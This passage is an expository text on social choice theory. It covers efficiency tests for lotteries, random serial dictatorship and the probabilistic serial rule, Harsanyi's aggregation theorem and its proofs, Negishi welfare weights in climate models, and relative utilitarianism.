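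2. For each efficient outcome x, introduce an unknown number α(x), the change in its probability. The changes must add up to zero.
3. For every person and every efficient outcome x, require that the changes for all outcomes at least as good as x for that person add up to zero or more. The shift then harms nobody.
4. Pick one person and one efficient outcome, and require that the matching sum from step 3 be at least 1. That person then gains. The number 1 is arbitrary, because we can multiply any solution by a positive number. Check by linear programming whether all these conditions have a solution.
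5. Repeat step 4 for every person and every efficient outcome. If there is never a solution, every mixture is ordinally efficient. If there is one, adding a small multiple of it to the even lottery over the efficient outcomes gives a better lottery.

For the five voters, the changes can be 1 for a and b and −1 for c and d. The changes for approved outcomes sum to 1 for voter 4 and 0 for everyone else, so the test finds a solution when it checks voter 4 and outcome a.

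If the even lottery over the efficient outcomes is itself efficient, so is every other mixture of them. We therefore need to run the slack test for ordinal efficiency only once, on the even lottery. If it passes, the dual programme gives utilities for which all efficient outcomes have the same total.

A group considering one particular lottery needs to test only that lottery. If it fails, solving the slack programme gives an ordinally efficient lottery that dominates it. The solution is efficient because any lottery that dominated it would have a larger total slack. For the toss between c and d, the solution is the toss between a and b. Aziz and colleagues prove that checking a lottery and finding an efficient improvement both take polynomial time.

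### Cases that need no test

In some cases, ex-post and ordinal efficiency always coincide, so the group can skip the test.

With two people, a switch between efficient outcomes that helps one must hurt the other, so they rank the efficient outcomes in opposite orders. We can make one person's utilities the negatives of the other's, and the two utilities then sum to zero at every efficient outcome.

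A mixture of at most three efficient outcomes is efficient. Any shift of probability among three outcomes either takes probability from only one of them or gives it to only one. If only one outcome loses probability and nobody is harmed, then everyone must find each gaining outcome at least as good as the losing one. If someone also benefits, the losing outcome is inefficient, which is a contradiction. The same argument, with the rankings reversed, covers the case where only one outcome gains probability.

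**Three people and at most five efficient outcomes.** With five outcomes, either at most two lose probability or at most two gain it. Suppose two lose it. Each person must rank one of these two last, so at least two people rank the same one last. That outcome can be efficient only if it is the third person's sole favourite, leaving aside outcomes that everyone finds exactly as good as it. Taking probability from it then harms the third person. Reversing the rankings again covers the other case.

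With approval preferences, the condition is that we can give people positive weights so that the approvers of each efficient outcome have the same total weight. This is always possible with at most four people. Equal weights work if all efficient outcomes have the same number of approvers. If the numbers differ, unequal weights are needed. For example, if one outcome is approved only by person 4 and the other three are each approved by two of persons 1, 2 and 3, then weights of 1, 1, 1 and 2 work. The five-voter example shows that suitable weights may not exist with five people.

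**Single-peaked preferences.** Suppose the outcomes lie on a line, such as possible levels of a tax, and each person has an ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. The efficient outcomes are those between the leftmost and rightmost ideal points. Among these, the person with the leftmost ideal point always prefers outcomes further left, and the person with the rightmost prefers outcomes further right. Any shift among them therefore harms one of these two people, however many others there are.

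Echenique and colleagues credit the limits on the numbers of people and outcomes to earlier work, which also showed that these limits cannot be relaxed. With three people and six efficient outcomes, or four people and four efficient outcomes, some rankings of the outcomes make a mixture of them inefficient.

### Random serial dictatorship

Many organisations that hand out places or rooms use random serial dictatorship to randomise among efficient outcomes. The organiser puts the people in a random order, with all orders equally likely. The first person narrows the outcomes to their favourites, the second narrows what is left to their own favourites, and so on. If several outcomes remain, the organiser picks one at random. When the group is dividing objects, each person in turn takes their favourite object from those still available.

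Every order leads to an efficient outcome. If another outcome were better for someone and worse for nobody, the first person in the order who prefers it would have ruled out the chosen one. Random serial dictatorship is therefore ex-post efficient.

The lottery is also ordinally efficient when everyone has a single favourite outcome, as they do under strict rankings. The first person's choice then determines the outcome, so the support contains only people's favourites. Any other lottery gives less probability to at least one outcome in the support, so anyone whose favourite it is would be less likely to get it.

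This guarantee still allows a lottery that everyone likes less than some other outcome. In the running example, random serial dictatorship tosses a coin between A and B. The toss is ordinally efficient, but both people prefer getting C for certain to the coin toss.

When voters' preferences have ties, random serial dictatorship can fail even ordinal efficiency. For the five voters, it chooses a with probability 14/30, b with 6/30, and c and d with 5/30 each. Splitting the probability of c and d equally between a and b raises voter 4's chance of an approved outcome from 14/30 to 19/30 and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Under approval preferences, random serial dictatorship gives every efficient outcome a positive probability, because an order that starts with all the approvers of an outcome leads to that outcome or an equivalent one. So it is ordinally efficient only when every other mixture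 of efficient outcomes is too.

Ties are unavoidable when a group divides objects and people care only about their own. Even with a strict ranking of four objects, a person is indifferent among the six ways of giving the other three to the other people. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, retell an example by Bogomolnaia and Moulin. Persons 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c, d, while persons 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c. Everyone has the same chances of getting their first to fourth choices:

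| Lottery | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| One coin toss for a and c between persons 1 and 2, another for b and d between persons 3 and 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The second lottery dominates the first. Under random serial dictatorship, persons 1 and 2 sometimes choose before the others, and then one of them takes b. When persons 3 and 4 choose first, one of them takes a. All four would gain by exchanging these chances before the draw, but after the draw no trade would benefit both sides.

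Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez also show that two lotteries can give everyone the same chances even though only one is ex-post efficient. With the same rankings, suppose a coin toss decides between two efficient assignments. Persons 1 to 4 get a, b, d and c in one, and c, d, b and a in the other. A toss between a, d, b, c and c, b, d, a would give everyone the same chances, but both of these assignments are inefficient, because persons 2 and 4 would want to swap objects afterwards. People who care only about their own chances have no reason to prefer the first toss, although only the first is ex-post efficient. Ordinal efficiency depends only on each person's chances, so it does not distinguish between the two tosses, and neither is ordinally efficient.

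### Efficiency, equal treatment and honest reports

The obvious remedy is to replace random serial dictatorship with a rule that always gives an ordinally efficient lottery. But random serial dictatorship also has the advantages of equal treatment and strategy-proofness. Equal treatment means that people who report the same ranking get the same lottery. Strategy-proofness means that reporting one's true ranking gives a lottery at least as good, by stochastic dominance, as any misreport.

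Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that no rule for assigning objects can combine these two properties with ordinal efficiency. The result requires at least four people, as *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility* (2020) notes.

For four people and four objects, this follows from a newer theorem. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, prove that in this case random serial dictatorship is the only strategy-proof and ex-post efficient rule that treats equals equally. An ordinally efficient rule is also ex-post efficient, so if it were strategy-proof and treated equals equally, it would have to be random serial dictatorship. But the example above shows that random serial dictatorship is not ordinally efficient.

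A group therefore has to give something up. Letting people choose in a fixed order is efficient and strategy-proof, but it favours those who come first. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's proposal, the probabilistic serial rule, gives up strategy-proofness. Everyone collects probability shares of their favourite remaining object at the same speed, and moves on to the next best one when it runs out. In the four-person example, persons 1 and 2 each get half of a, while persons 3 and 4 each get half of b. They then share c and d in the same way, which produces the better lottery in the table.

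Someone can manipulate this rule by lying about their preferences. Suppose persons 3 and 4 rank the objects b, c, d, a instead. If person 1 is honest, they get a with probability 1/2, and c and d with probability 1/4 each. If person 1 claims to like b best and a second, they get a third of b before it runs out and then a third of a. Their chance of getting a or b rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so person 1 benefits from lying if they value these two almost equally and the others very little.

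For larger groups, rules other than random serial dictatorship can also be strategy-proof, ex-post efficient and fair to equals. Basteck and Ehlers (2025) showed this in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, settling a long-standing question. But they also proved that no strategy-proof rule satisfying bounded invariance dominates random serial dictatorship. Bounded invariance requires that when someone changes their ranking only below a certain object, nobody's chance of getting that object changes.

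The conflict is even sharper for collective choices in general. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) considers rules that treat all people alike and all outcomes alike. With at least four people, at least four outcomes and ties allowed, every ordinally efficient rule of this kind sometimes lets a person gain by lying, whatever their utilities are. A computer search reduced the proof to 94 constraints on 47 sets of rankings, and a second program verified it.

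Asking people for their utilities instead of their rankings does not remove the conflict. As Brandl and colleagues recount, Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that no rule for assigning objects can be efficient for the reported utilities, strategy-proof and fair to people with the same utilities. Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, found that a rule may not even be able to use the extra information. They studied three people and three objects, and added two requirements to efficiency and strategy-proofness:

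- **Continuity.** A small change in one person's reported utilities that leaves their ranking the same changes the lotteries only slightly.
- **Non-bossiness.** Nobody can change other people's lotteries by a report that leaves their own lottery the same.

Any rule that satisfies all four requirements uses only the rankings. Whether this holds for more people is an open question. Such a rule gives the same lotteries for all utilities that agree with the rankings, so it must be efficient for all of them. It therefore cannot give three people with the same ranking an equal chance of every object.

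Restricting the random order also trades fairness for efficiency. Heo and colleagues report that serial dictatorship remains ordinally efficient if the organiser randomises only the order of three consecutive people and fixes everyone else's place. They show that the organiser can randomise the order of only two consecutive people if the result must be efficient under all utilities that agree with the rankings.

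A group that can rely on honest reports has better options. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) builds on a market that Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser designed in 1979. Everyone gets the same budget of artificial money to buy chances of getting the objects. Nobody envies anyone else's lottery, because they could have bought it themselves. If people have expected-utility preferences and each buys the lottery they like best among those they can afford, choosing the cheapest if several tie, the result is also efficient for their reported utilities.

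The loss from keeping random serial dictatorship depends on the size of the group and what it is dividing. According to Echenique and colleagues, Manea proved in 2009 that as the numbers of people and objects grow, the share of possible rankings for which ex-post and ordinal efficiency coincide shrinks to zero. But a lottery can fall short of ordinal efficiency by a tiny margin. *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives* cites a 2010 proof by Yeon-Koo Che and Fuhito Kojima that random serial dictatorship and the probabilistic serial rule become equivalent in large markets. The inefficiency therefore disappears in the limit. This is reassuring for a school district with many places at each school, but not for four people dividing four different rooms.

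## Deriving one set of weights for every choice: Harsanyi's theorem

The tests so far apply to one choice at a time. A group can pass them every time even if no single set of weights fits all its choices, as with the committee that picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem gives conditions under which a single set of weights fits every comparison between lotteries.

### Efficient choices without fixed weights

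Even a group that follows one principled rule may need different weights for different choices. In 1950 John Nash proposed a bargaining rule that picks the option with the highest product of gains. A person's gain is their utility from the option minus their utility if the group fails to agree. If some option lets everyone gain, the rule's choice is efficient, because raising one person's gain without lowering anyone else's would raise the product.

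Suppose two people both get 0 if they fail to agree. Compare two menus, each of which includes all lotteries over its outcomes:

| Menu | Outcomes | Option with the highest product | Its utilities | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Q (1, 0) and R (0, 1) | Even lottery on Q and R | (½, ½) | 1 and 1 |
| Second | Q (1, 0) and T (0, 2) | Even lottery on Q and T | (½, 1) | 2 and 1 |

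If Q has probability p, the product is p(1 − p) in the first menu and 2p(1 − p) in the second, and both are highest at one half. Each choice lies in the middle of a line segment, so only one ratio of weights fits it. The weights that fit the first choice, 1 and 1, give T the highest sum in the second menu. The weights that fit the second choice, 2 and 1, give Q the highest sum in the first menu. The menus differ only in that person 2 has twice as much to gain in the second, which doesn't change the choice because it doubles every product.

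Peitler and Schlag (2024) prove in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that no social preference with expected utility always leads to Nash's choices. On the first menu, Nash's rule picks only the even lottery, so the social preference would have to rank it above both Q and R. But expected utility ranks an even lottery halfway between its two outcomes, so it cannot rank above both. The same argument applies to any other rule that picks only the even lottery from this menu. Someone who values the fair chance for its own sake may therefore reject Harsanyi's assumption that the social preference has expected utility.

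### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns all lotteries over a set of outcomes, and it has three conditions:

- Each person i has expected-utility preferences, with a utility function uᵢ.
- The social preference also ranks lotteries by expected utility, with a utility function V.
- **Pareto indifference.** If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the social preference.

Under these conditions, there are weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b such that

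V(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + b for every outcome x.

The same equation holds for lotteries, because both sides are averages over outcomes. The constant adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Conversely, if V has this form and each person gets the same utility from two lotteries, the lotteries also have equal social utility.

The social preference can belong to a single person. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, describe Harsanyi's "moral observer" as any individual who adopts a moral point of view and forms moral preferences distinct from their personal ones. Two observers can both satisfy the conditions but have different weights if they disagree about how much each person's utility should count.

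Mongin (1994) recounts in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that Harsanyi considered the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial". Mongin also warns against confusing this theorem with Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem, which relies on a version of the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment that the aggregation theorem does not use.

### Why the fourth outcome must score 3

Take two people and four outcomes. Suppose we already know the social utility of three of them:

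| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Social utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 1 | ? |

The even lottery on P and S gives each person an expected utility of one half. So does the even lottery on Q and R. Both people are therefore indifferent between the two lotteries, and by Pareto indifference the social preference is too. Since it ranks lotteries by expected utility,

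½ × 0 + ½ × V(S) = ½ × 2 + ½ × 1,

so V(S) = 3. The social utility is 2u₁ + u₂ at all four outcomes.

If V(S) were 4, the social preference would rank the lottery on P and S above the one on Q and R, although both people are indifferent between them. An observer might prefer the lottery on P and S because it always treats the two people alike, while the other always leaves one worse off than the other person. Pareto indifference rules out such a concern for equality unless it already affects the people's own utilities.

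Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the same comparison to derive the sum for outcomes between the extremes. Let X give the two people utilities of 0.7 and 0.4, let Y give them 0.7 and 0, and let Z give them 0 and 0.4. For both people, Y is as good as a 70 per cent chance of Q with P otherwise, so its social utility is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. By the same reasoning, Z's is 0.4. The even lottery on P and X gives both people the same expected utilities as the even lottery on Y and Z, so V(X) = 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the adding comes mainly from expected utility theory, where it follows from the laws of probability. The Pareto principle links two people gaining together to each gaining separately with equal probability.

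Neither assumption is enough alone, as we can see by using the product of utilities. If we rank lotteries by the product of the two expected utilities, both even lotteries score ¼, as Pareto indifference requires. But Q and R each score 0 while their even lottery scores ¼, which violates expected utility. If we instead multiply the utilities at each outcome and then average, the ranking satisfies expected utility but violates Pareto indifference, because the lottery on P and S scores ½ and the one on Q and R scores 0.

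### The proof in five steps

The proof by Peitler and Schlag extends the argument about S to any finite number of people and outcomes:

1. Make a column of numbers for each outcome, with a 1 at the top and everyone's utilities below it. In the example, the columns are (1, 0, 0) for P, (1, 1, 0) for Q, (1, 0, 1) for R and (1, 1, 1) for S.
2. If we can produce one column by multiplying other columns by numbers and adding the results, set that outcome aside. Repeat this until no remaining column is such a combination of the others. Here S = Q + R − P, so we set S aside and keep P, Q and R.
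3. Find weights and a constant that match the social utilities of the remaining outcomes. This is always possible, because when the columns of a table are independent, combinations of its rows can produce any list of numbers. For P, Q and R, the solution is w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 and b = 0.
4. Turn each combination from step 2 into two lotteries. Its coefficients add up to 1, since every column has a 1 at the top. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives S + P = Q + R, and dividing by 2 gives the two even lotteries. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the social preference is too. V(S) must therefore equal V(Q) + V(R) − V(P).
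5. The weighted sum from step 3 follows the same equation, because each person's utility does. It already matches V at the outcomes we kept, so it also matches V at those we set aside.

If step 2 sets nothing aside, Pareto indifference restricts nothing and any social utilities fit. With only P, Q and R, an observer could choose any three numbers for V. In the running example, the observer can likewise choose any social utilities for A, B and C, but not for D. Both people find D as good as a lottery that gives A, B and C probabilities of 9/44, 29/44 and 6/44, so D's social utility must be the average of theirs, weighted by those probabilities. The theorem therefore restricts an observer more when there are many outcomes and few people.

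*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a shorter, geometric proof. It treats each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. If V is not a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, then its list has a nonzero part perpendicular to everyone's utilities and to the constant functions. If V(S) is 4 in the example, this part is ¼ at P and S, and −¼ at Q and R. If we start from the even lottery on all outcomes and shift the probabilities slightly in this direction, nobody's expected utility changes but the social utility rises, which contradicts Pareto indifference.

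### What determines the signs of the weights

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. With V = u₁ − u₂, for instance, the social preference is indifferent whenever both people are, but it treats every gain to person 2 as a loss. Stronger conditions exclude this. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses the economist John Weymark's results on the subject into one theorem:

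| Condition on the social preference | Weights |
|---|---|
| **Pareto indifference.** If everyone is indifferent between p and q, so is the social preference. | Any sign |
| **Semistrong Pareto.** If p is at least as good as q for everyone, it is socially at least as good. | All can be zero or positive |
| **Strong Pareto.** Semistrong Pareto holds, and if p is also better for someone, it is socially better. | All can be positive |

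With P and R available, we can find the sign of person 2's weight by comparing them. The two outcomes differ only for person 2, who prefers R, and V(R) − V(P) equals that person's weight. Semistrong Pareto therefore makes the weight nonnegative, and strong Pareto makes it positive.

Where no such pair of outcomes exists, Hänni proves the result for semistrong Pareto with a separating plane. If V does not have the form b + w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ with non-negative weights, a plane separates it from all the functions that do, and this plane gives a list of changes in the probabilities. Adding a small multiple of these changes to the even lottery on all outcomes produces a lottery that is at least as good for everyone but socially worse, which violates semistrong Pareto.

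We can also require only that society strictly prefer one lottery to another whenever everyone does. This is enough for non-negative weights, not all zero, if there are two lotteries, p\* and q\*, such that everyone strictly prefers p\* to q\*. Suppose that p is at least as good as q for everyone. If we mix a small chance of p\* into p and the same chance of q\* into q, everyone strictly prefers the first mixture, so it is socially better. As the chance shrinks to zero, it follows that p cannot be socially worse than q. Without a pair like p\* and q\*, the condition may allow any social preference, as it does when two people have exactly opposite preferences and so never strictly prefer the same lottery.

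Strong Pareto for a whole ranking demands more than efficiency for each choice. Mongin notes that the theorem also covers convex sets of options without uncertainty, such as the quarter disc, if mixtures of options replace lotteries. There, (0, 1) is better than (0, 0) for person 2 and equally good for person 1, so strong Pareto makes person 2's weight positive. As we saw, (1, 0) never maximises a weighted sum with positive weights. An observer whose social preference meets all these conditions can therefore never choose (1, 0) from the full quarter disc, even though it is efficient.

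### When the weights are unique

Once we fix the utility functions, including V, the weights in the example with P, Q, R and S are unique, because V(Q) − V(P) is person 1's weight and V(R) − V(P) is person 2's. The general condition for uniqueness is Independent Prospects, which requires that for each person there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. If we change only V's unit, all the weights change by the same factor.

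The condition fails if one person's utility depends entirely on other people's. Let persons 1 and 2 be children, and add a parent whose utility is the sum of theirs. The parent's utilities for P, Q, R and S are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and many sets of weights now give the same social utilities:

| Child 1 | Child 2 | Parent | Social utilities of P, Q, R and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 1, 3 |
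| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 2, 1, 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 2, 1, 3 |

The ranking of lotteries is the same in every row, so we cannot infer from it whether the observer gives child 1 two or three times as much weight as child 2, or whether the parent gets any weight.

Independent Prospects guarantees unique weights, but non-negative weights can be unique without it. If the social utility in the family is child 1's utility, the only non-negative weights that fit are 1 for child 1 and 0 for the other two, because any positive weight for the parent would require a negative weight for child 2 to cancel it. Amarante (2017), in *Uniqueness of the weights in Harsanyi-type theorems*, derives a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness from a theorem about extending linear functions.

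Unique weights need not be equal, and like all welfare weights they depend on the utility scales. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this point about Lin Zhou's 1997 version of the theorem. No version could guarantee equal weights unless the scales of people's utilities were themselves meaningful.

### The gap in Harsanyi's proof

Peitler and Schlag write that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake. More specifically, d'Aspremont and Mongin write that Harsanyi used Independent Prospects without stating it. The proof builds the sum from prospects in which only one person's utility differs from zero. In the family, no such prospect exists for the parent, whose utility can differ from zero only if a child's does too, so the original proof does not cover this case.

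The theorem still holds for the family, because the five-step proof never requires changing one person's utility alone. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin, Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in 1981 showed that the theorem does not need Independent Prospects. Border then gave a short proof using a separating hyperplane in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985). Most of the early proofs still assumed that certain combinations of utilities were attainable, but Mongin reports that this assumption is also unnecessary.

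The repair separates the existence of weights from their uniqueness, which the original proof conflated. Some weights always exist under Harsanyi's three conditions, whether or not people's interests can vary independently. Independent Prospects affects only whether those weights are unique.

### One set of weights when preferences change

Harsanyi's weights fit every lottery, but only for one list of individual preferences. Suppose the social utility is 2u₁ + u₂, and then person 1's preferences change. The new social utility could be u₁ + 5u₂, where u₁ now represents the new preferences, and the theorem's conditions would hold both before and after the change. The economist Amartya Sen objected that a utilitarian's weights should not depend on the utilities to be added.

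Mongin answers this objection with a version of the theorem for a rule that assigns a social preference to every possible list of utility functions. For each list, the social preference must satisfy expected utility and Pareto indifference. Mongin also requires a form of Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which connects the lists. If each person's utilities for p and q are the same in two lists, the rule must rank p and q the same way under both.

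With at least three outcomes, a single set of weights then works for all lists of utility functions, and it is unique up to a common factor. Semistrong Pareto again makes the weights non-negative, and strong Pareto makes them positive. The main step of the proof shows that the ranking of two lotteries can depend only on their utility vectors, so one ranking of utility vectors applies to every list. Because this ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms, it must order the vectors by a weighted sum of utilities.

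This version requires more than Harsanyi's. Its rule takes utility numbers as inputs, so doubling person 1's numbers doubles that person's influence even if their preferences stay the same. The numbers must therefore already be comparable between people, and preferences over lotteries do not provide that comparison.

One set of weights may also not be enough if people cannot compare some lotteries. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon represent each person, and society, by a set of utility functions instead of one. Under the Pareto principle, each social utility function is a weighted sum of individual ones, one from each person's set, and different social functions may use different weights. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) adds a complementary principle, under which, for every choice of one function from each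 person's set, some social utility function is essentially a weighted sum of them.

### When the conditions nearly hold

An observer may respect the Pareto principle in most cases and depart from it slightly in others. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, studies how far such an observer can be from a weighted sum. The observer's ranking still satisfies expected utility, but semistrong Pareto now has some slack, ε ≥ 0. If p is at least as good as q for everyone, then

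V(p) ≥ V(q) − ε.

This condition holds exactly when some weighted sum W, with non-negative weights and a constant, differs from V by at most ε/2 at every lottery.

For one direction, suppose W is that close to V, and p is at least as good as q for everyone. Then W(p) ≥ W(q). V(p) is at most ε/2 below W(p), and V(q) is at most ε/2 above W(q), so V(p) ≥ V(q) − ε. For the other direction, Nascimento applies the minimax theorem to a game in which one player chooses weights to bring the sum close to V and the other chooses pairs of lotteries on which V violates the Pareto condition.

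In the example, suppose the observer gives S a social utility of 3.2 instead of 3. The even lottery on P and S then scores 1.6, and the one on Q and R scores 1.5, although both people are indifferent. This gap of 0.1 is the largest violation. By the theorem, some weighted sum stays within 0.05 of V, and 2.1u₁ + 1.1u₂ − 0.05 does:

| Outcome | Observer's utility | Weighted sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
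| P | 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Q | 2 | 2.05 | −0.05 |
| R | 1 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| S | 3.2 | 3.15 | 0.05 |

No other weights give a sum closer to V, because with finitely many outcomes the distance from V to the nearest weighted sum is exactly half the largest violation. The observer's ranking may still differ from the ranking by W when W(p) and W(q) are close, but if W(p) exceeds W(q) by more than ε, the observer also prefers p.

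The same bound holds for a relaxed version of Pareto indifference, except that the weights may then be negative.

The bound is more informative when ε is smaller relative to the range of V. Nascimento adapts an example from Weymark with two people who have opposite preferences. Person 1's utilities for three outcomes are 1, 0 and 0, while person 2's are 0, 1 and 1. Both are indifferent between the last two outcomes. If the observer's utilities are 0, 0 and 1, the largest violation is as large as the whole range of V, so the theorem gives no useful approximation. If they are 0, 0.9 and 1, the largest violation is 0.1, and the weighted sum 0.95u₂ is within 0.05 of V.

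Curved sets again make positive weights harder to guarantee. In the exact theorem, strong Pareto is enough. In the version with slack, Nascimento also needs a condition based on Geoffrion's proper efficiency, unless the options are lotteries over finitely many outcomes or have a similarly flat-sided structure.

Even where positive weights exist, they may not show that the observer takes everyone's utility into account. Suppose that V = u₁ in the example with P, Q, R and S, so that the observer ignores person 2. This violates strong Pareto, because the observer ranks R no higher than P. Yet for every ε > 0, the relaxed version of strong Pareto holds, and the sum u₁ + εu₂ − ε/2, which gives both people positive weight, is within ε/2 of V.

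## Setting the weights and the utility scales

Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist, but we can't interpret them until we fix the units of utility. In the example with outcomes P, Q, R and S, the social utility was 2u₁ + u₂. If we double person 1's utilities and halve that person's weight, S still scores 1 × 2 + 1 = 3, and no choice changes. But the observer seems to count person 1 twice as much as person 2 on the old scale and both people equally on the new one.

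Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, describe the observer's attitude without a utility scale. In this example, if we move one percentage point of probability from person 1's best outcome to their worst, without affecting anyone else, we must move two points from person 2's worst outcome to their best to leave the observer indifferent. This rate is the same whichever utility scales we use. It describes how the observer trades one person's interests against the other's, but gives us no reason to think the trade-off is right.

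### Recovering weights from an existing outcome

One way to set the weights is to infer them from past outcomes. In 1960 Takashi Negishi proved that a competitive market equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, the utility they would get from one more unit of money.

Suppose two regions with equal populations share 44 units of a single good. The rich region consumes 40 units and the poor one 4, and both get utility ln c from consuming c units. One more unit adds about 1/40 to the rich region's utility and 1/4 to the poor one's. With a weight of 40 on the rich region and 4 on the poor one, these gains count equally, so no transfer raises the weighted sum. With equal weights, the best division would be 22 units each.

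In more complicated economies, we don't know the equilibrium at the start. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes how to find it. We guess the weights, maximise the weighted sum, and check how far each person's consumption is from what they can afford. We then adjust the weights to reduce these gaps and repeat. If we start from equal weights in the example, the rich region gets 18 units less than it can afford, so we raise its weight. The weights settle at a ratio of 40 to 4.

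The method works equally well for any other division that leaves both regions something. It would give weights of 30 and 14 if the regions owned 30 and 14 units, and weights of 4 and 40 if they owned 4 and 40. Each such division maximises the weighted sum that uses its own weights, so the fact that the current division does so is not a reason to keep it.

This matters in practice because Negishi weights are common in regional climate models, which compare the costs of cutting emissions with the damage avoided. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, names RICE, MERGE, REMIND and WITCH as examples. According to Stanton, modellers first run such a model without weights and without trade or transfers between regions. They then set each region's weight in each period to the inverse of its marginal utility of consumption, and run the model again.

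Without these weights, a model could raise total utility by moving income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal. Stanton quotes modellers who feared that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". The weights remove this gain by making a dollar count the same in every region. They also lead to a single worldwide carbon price, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost.

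Stanton objects that the weights treat welfare as more valuable in rich regions. The objection depends on the models' assumption that everyone has the same utility function. If the rich region's utility were 10 ln c, the two weights in the example would be equal and the choices would stay the same. But a modeller who rescaled utility this way would have to claim that rich people gain ten times as much utility as poor people from the same percentage rise in consumption.

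Stanton also finds the models inconsistent, because they assume that a dollar matters less to richer future generations but not to richer regions today. Lang reports that the weights change from period to period, which distorts how each region trades present against future consumption and makes the result inefficient. Negishi's original weights avoid this problem because they are constant over time.

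The economist William Nordhaus, who helped to develop RICE, has a more modest interpretation. According to Lang, he wrote that if the underlying distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is only an algorithm for simulating markets. On that reading the circularity is harmless, but the model's "optimal" carbon price is not a recommendation without a separate ethical argument for the weights.

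Lang first gives everyone equal weight, then treats the lack of international transfers as a limit on what is feasible. In RICE, this raises the best uniform carbon price for 2025 by about 15 per cent. If prices can differ between regions, they are higher in rich regions and lower in poor ones, and cumulative emissions are 21 per cent lower than with Negishi weights. The uniform price rises mainly because Africa, which has the highest marginal damages and the fastest population growth, counts for more. Lang's theoretical model shows that equal weights could also lower the price if damages and costs had a different pattern.

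Even a planner who wants to leave global inequality alone has to choose between sets of weights. In *Coase Meets Negishi*, Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) derive different weights from different property rights. Those who benefit from emission cuts must pay for them if countries have a right to pollute, while polluters pay if countries have a right to be free of pollution. Each regime leads to a different efficient outcome, and Negishi weights correspond to a mixture of the two regimes.

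### Scaling everyone's utility from 0 to 1

Another approach is to give each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, and then add without weights. This rule is called relative utilitarianism. In the running example, it gives these totals:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.67 | 1.37 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.05 |

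C wins, and multiplying person 2's original utilities by ten no longer makes a difference, because the rescaling cancels it.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice. They consider rules that assign a social preference over lotteries to every list of individual preferences. Börgers and Choo's discussion brings out four main conditions:

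- **Anonymity.** If two people swap preferences, the social preference stays the same.
- **Independence of redundant alternatives.** An outcome is redundant if some lottery over the others is exactly as good for everyone, as D is in the running example. People's preferences about redundant outcomes do not affect the social ranking of the rest.
- **Monotonicity.** Social preferences respond positively to individual ones, in a very weak sense.
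- **Continuity.** Small changes in individual preferences do not cause certain kinds of jump in the social preference.

Without continuity, someone's weight could depend on how many other people share their preferences. But the continuity condition has to be intricate, because relative utilitarianism itself can be discontinuous. Börgers and Choo give an example with three outcomes. Person 1's utilities are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and person 2's are 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1, so the second outcome is the best for every positive ε, but all three tie at ε = 0.

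The second condition replaces Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which lets the social ranking of x and y depend only on how people rank x and y. Dhillon and Mertens explain that they mainly remove the requirement that social preferences ignore how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. We can only measure the strength of a preference between x and y by comparing both with something else.

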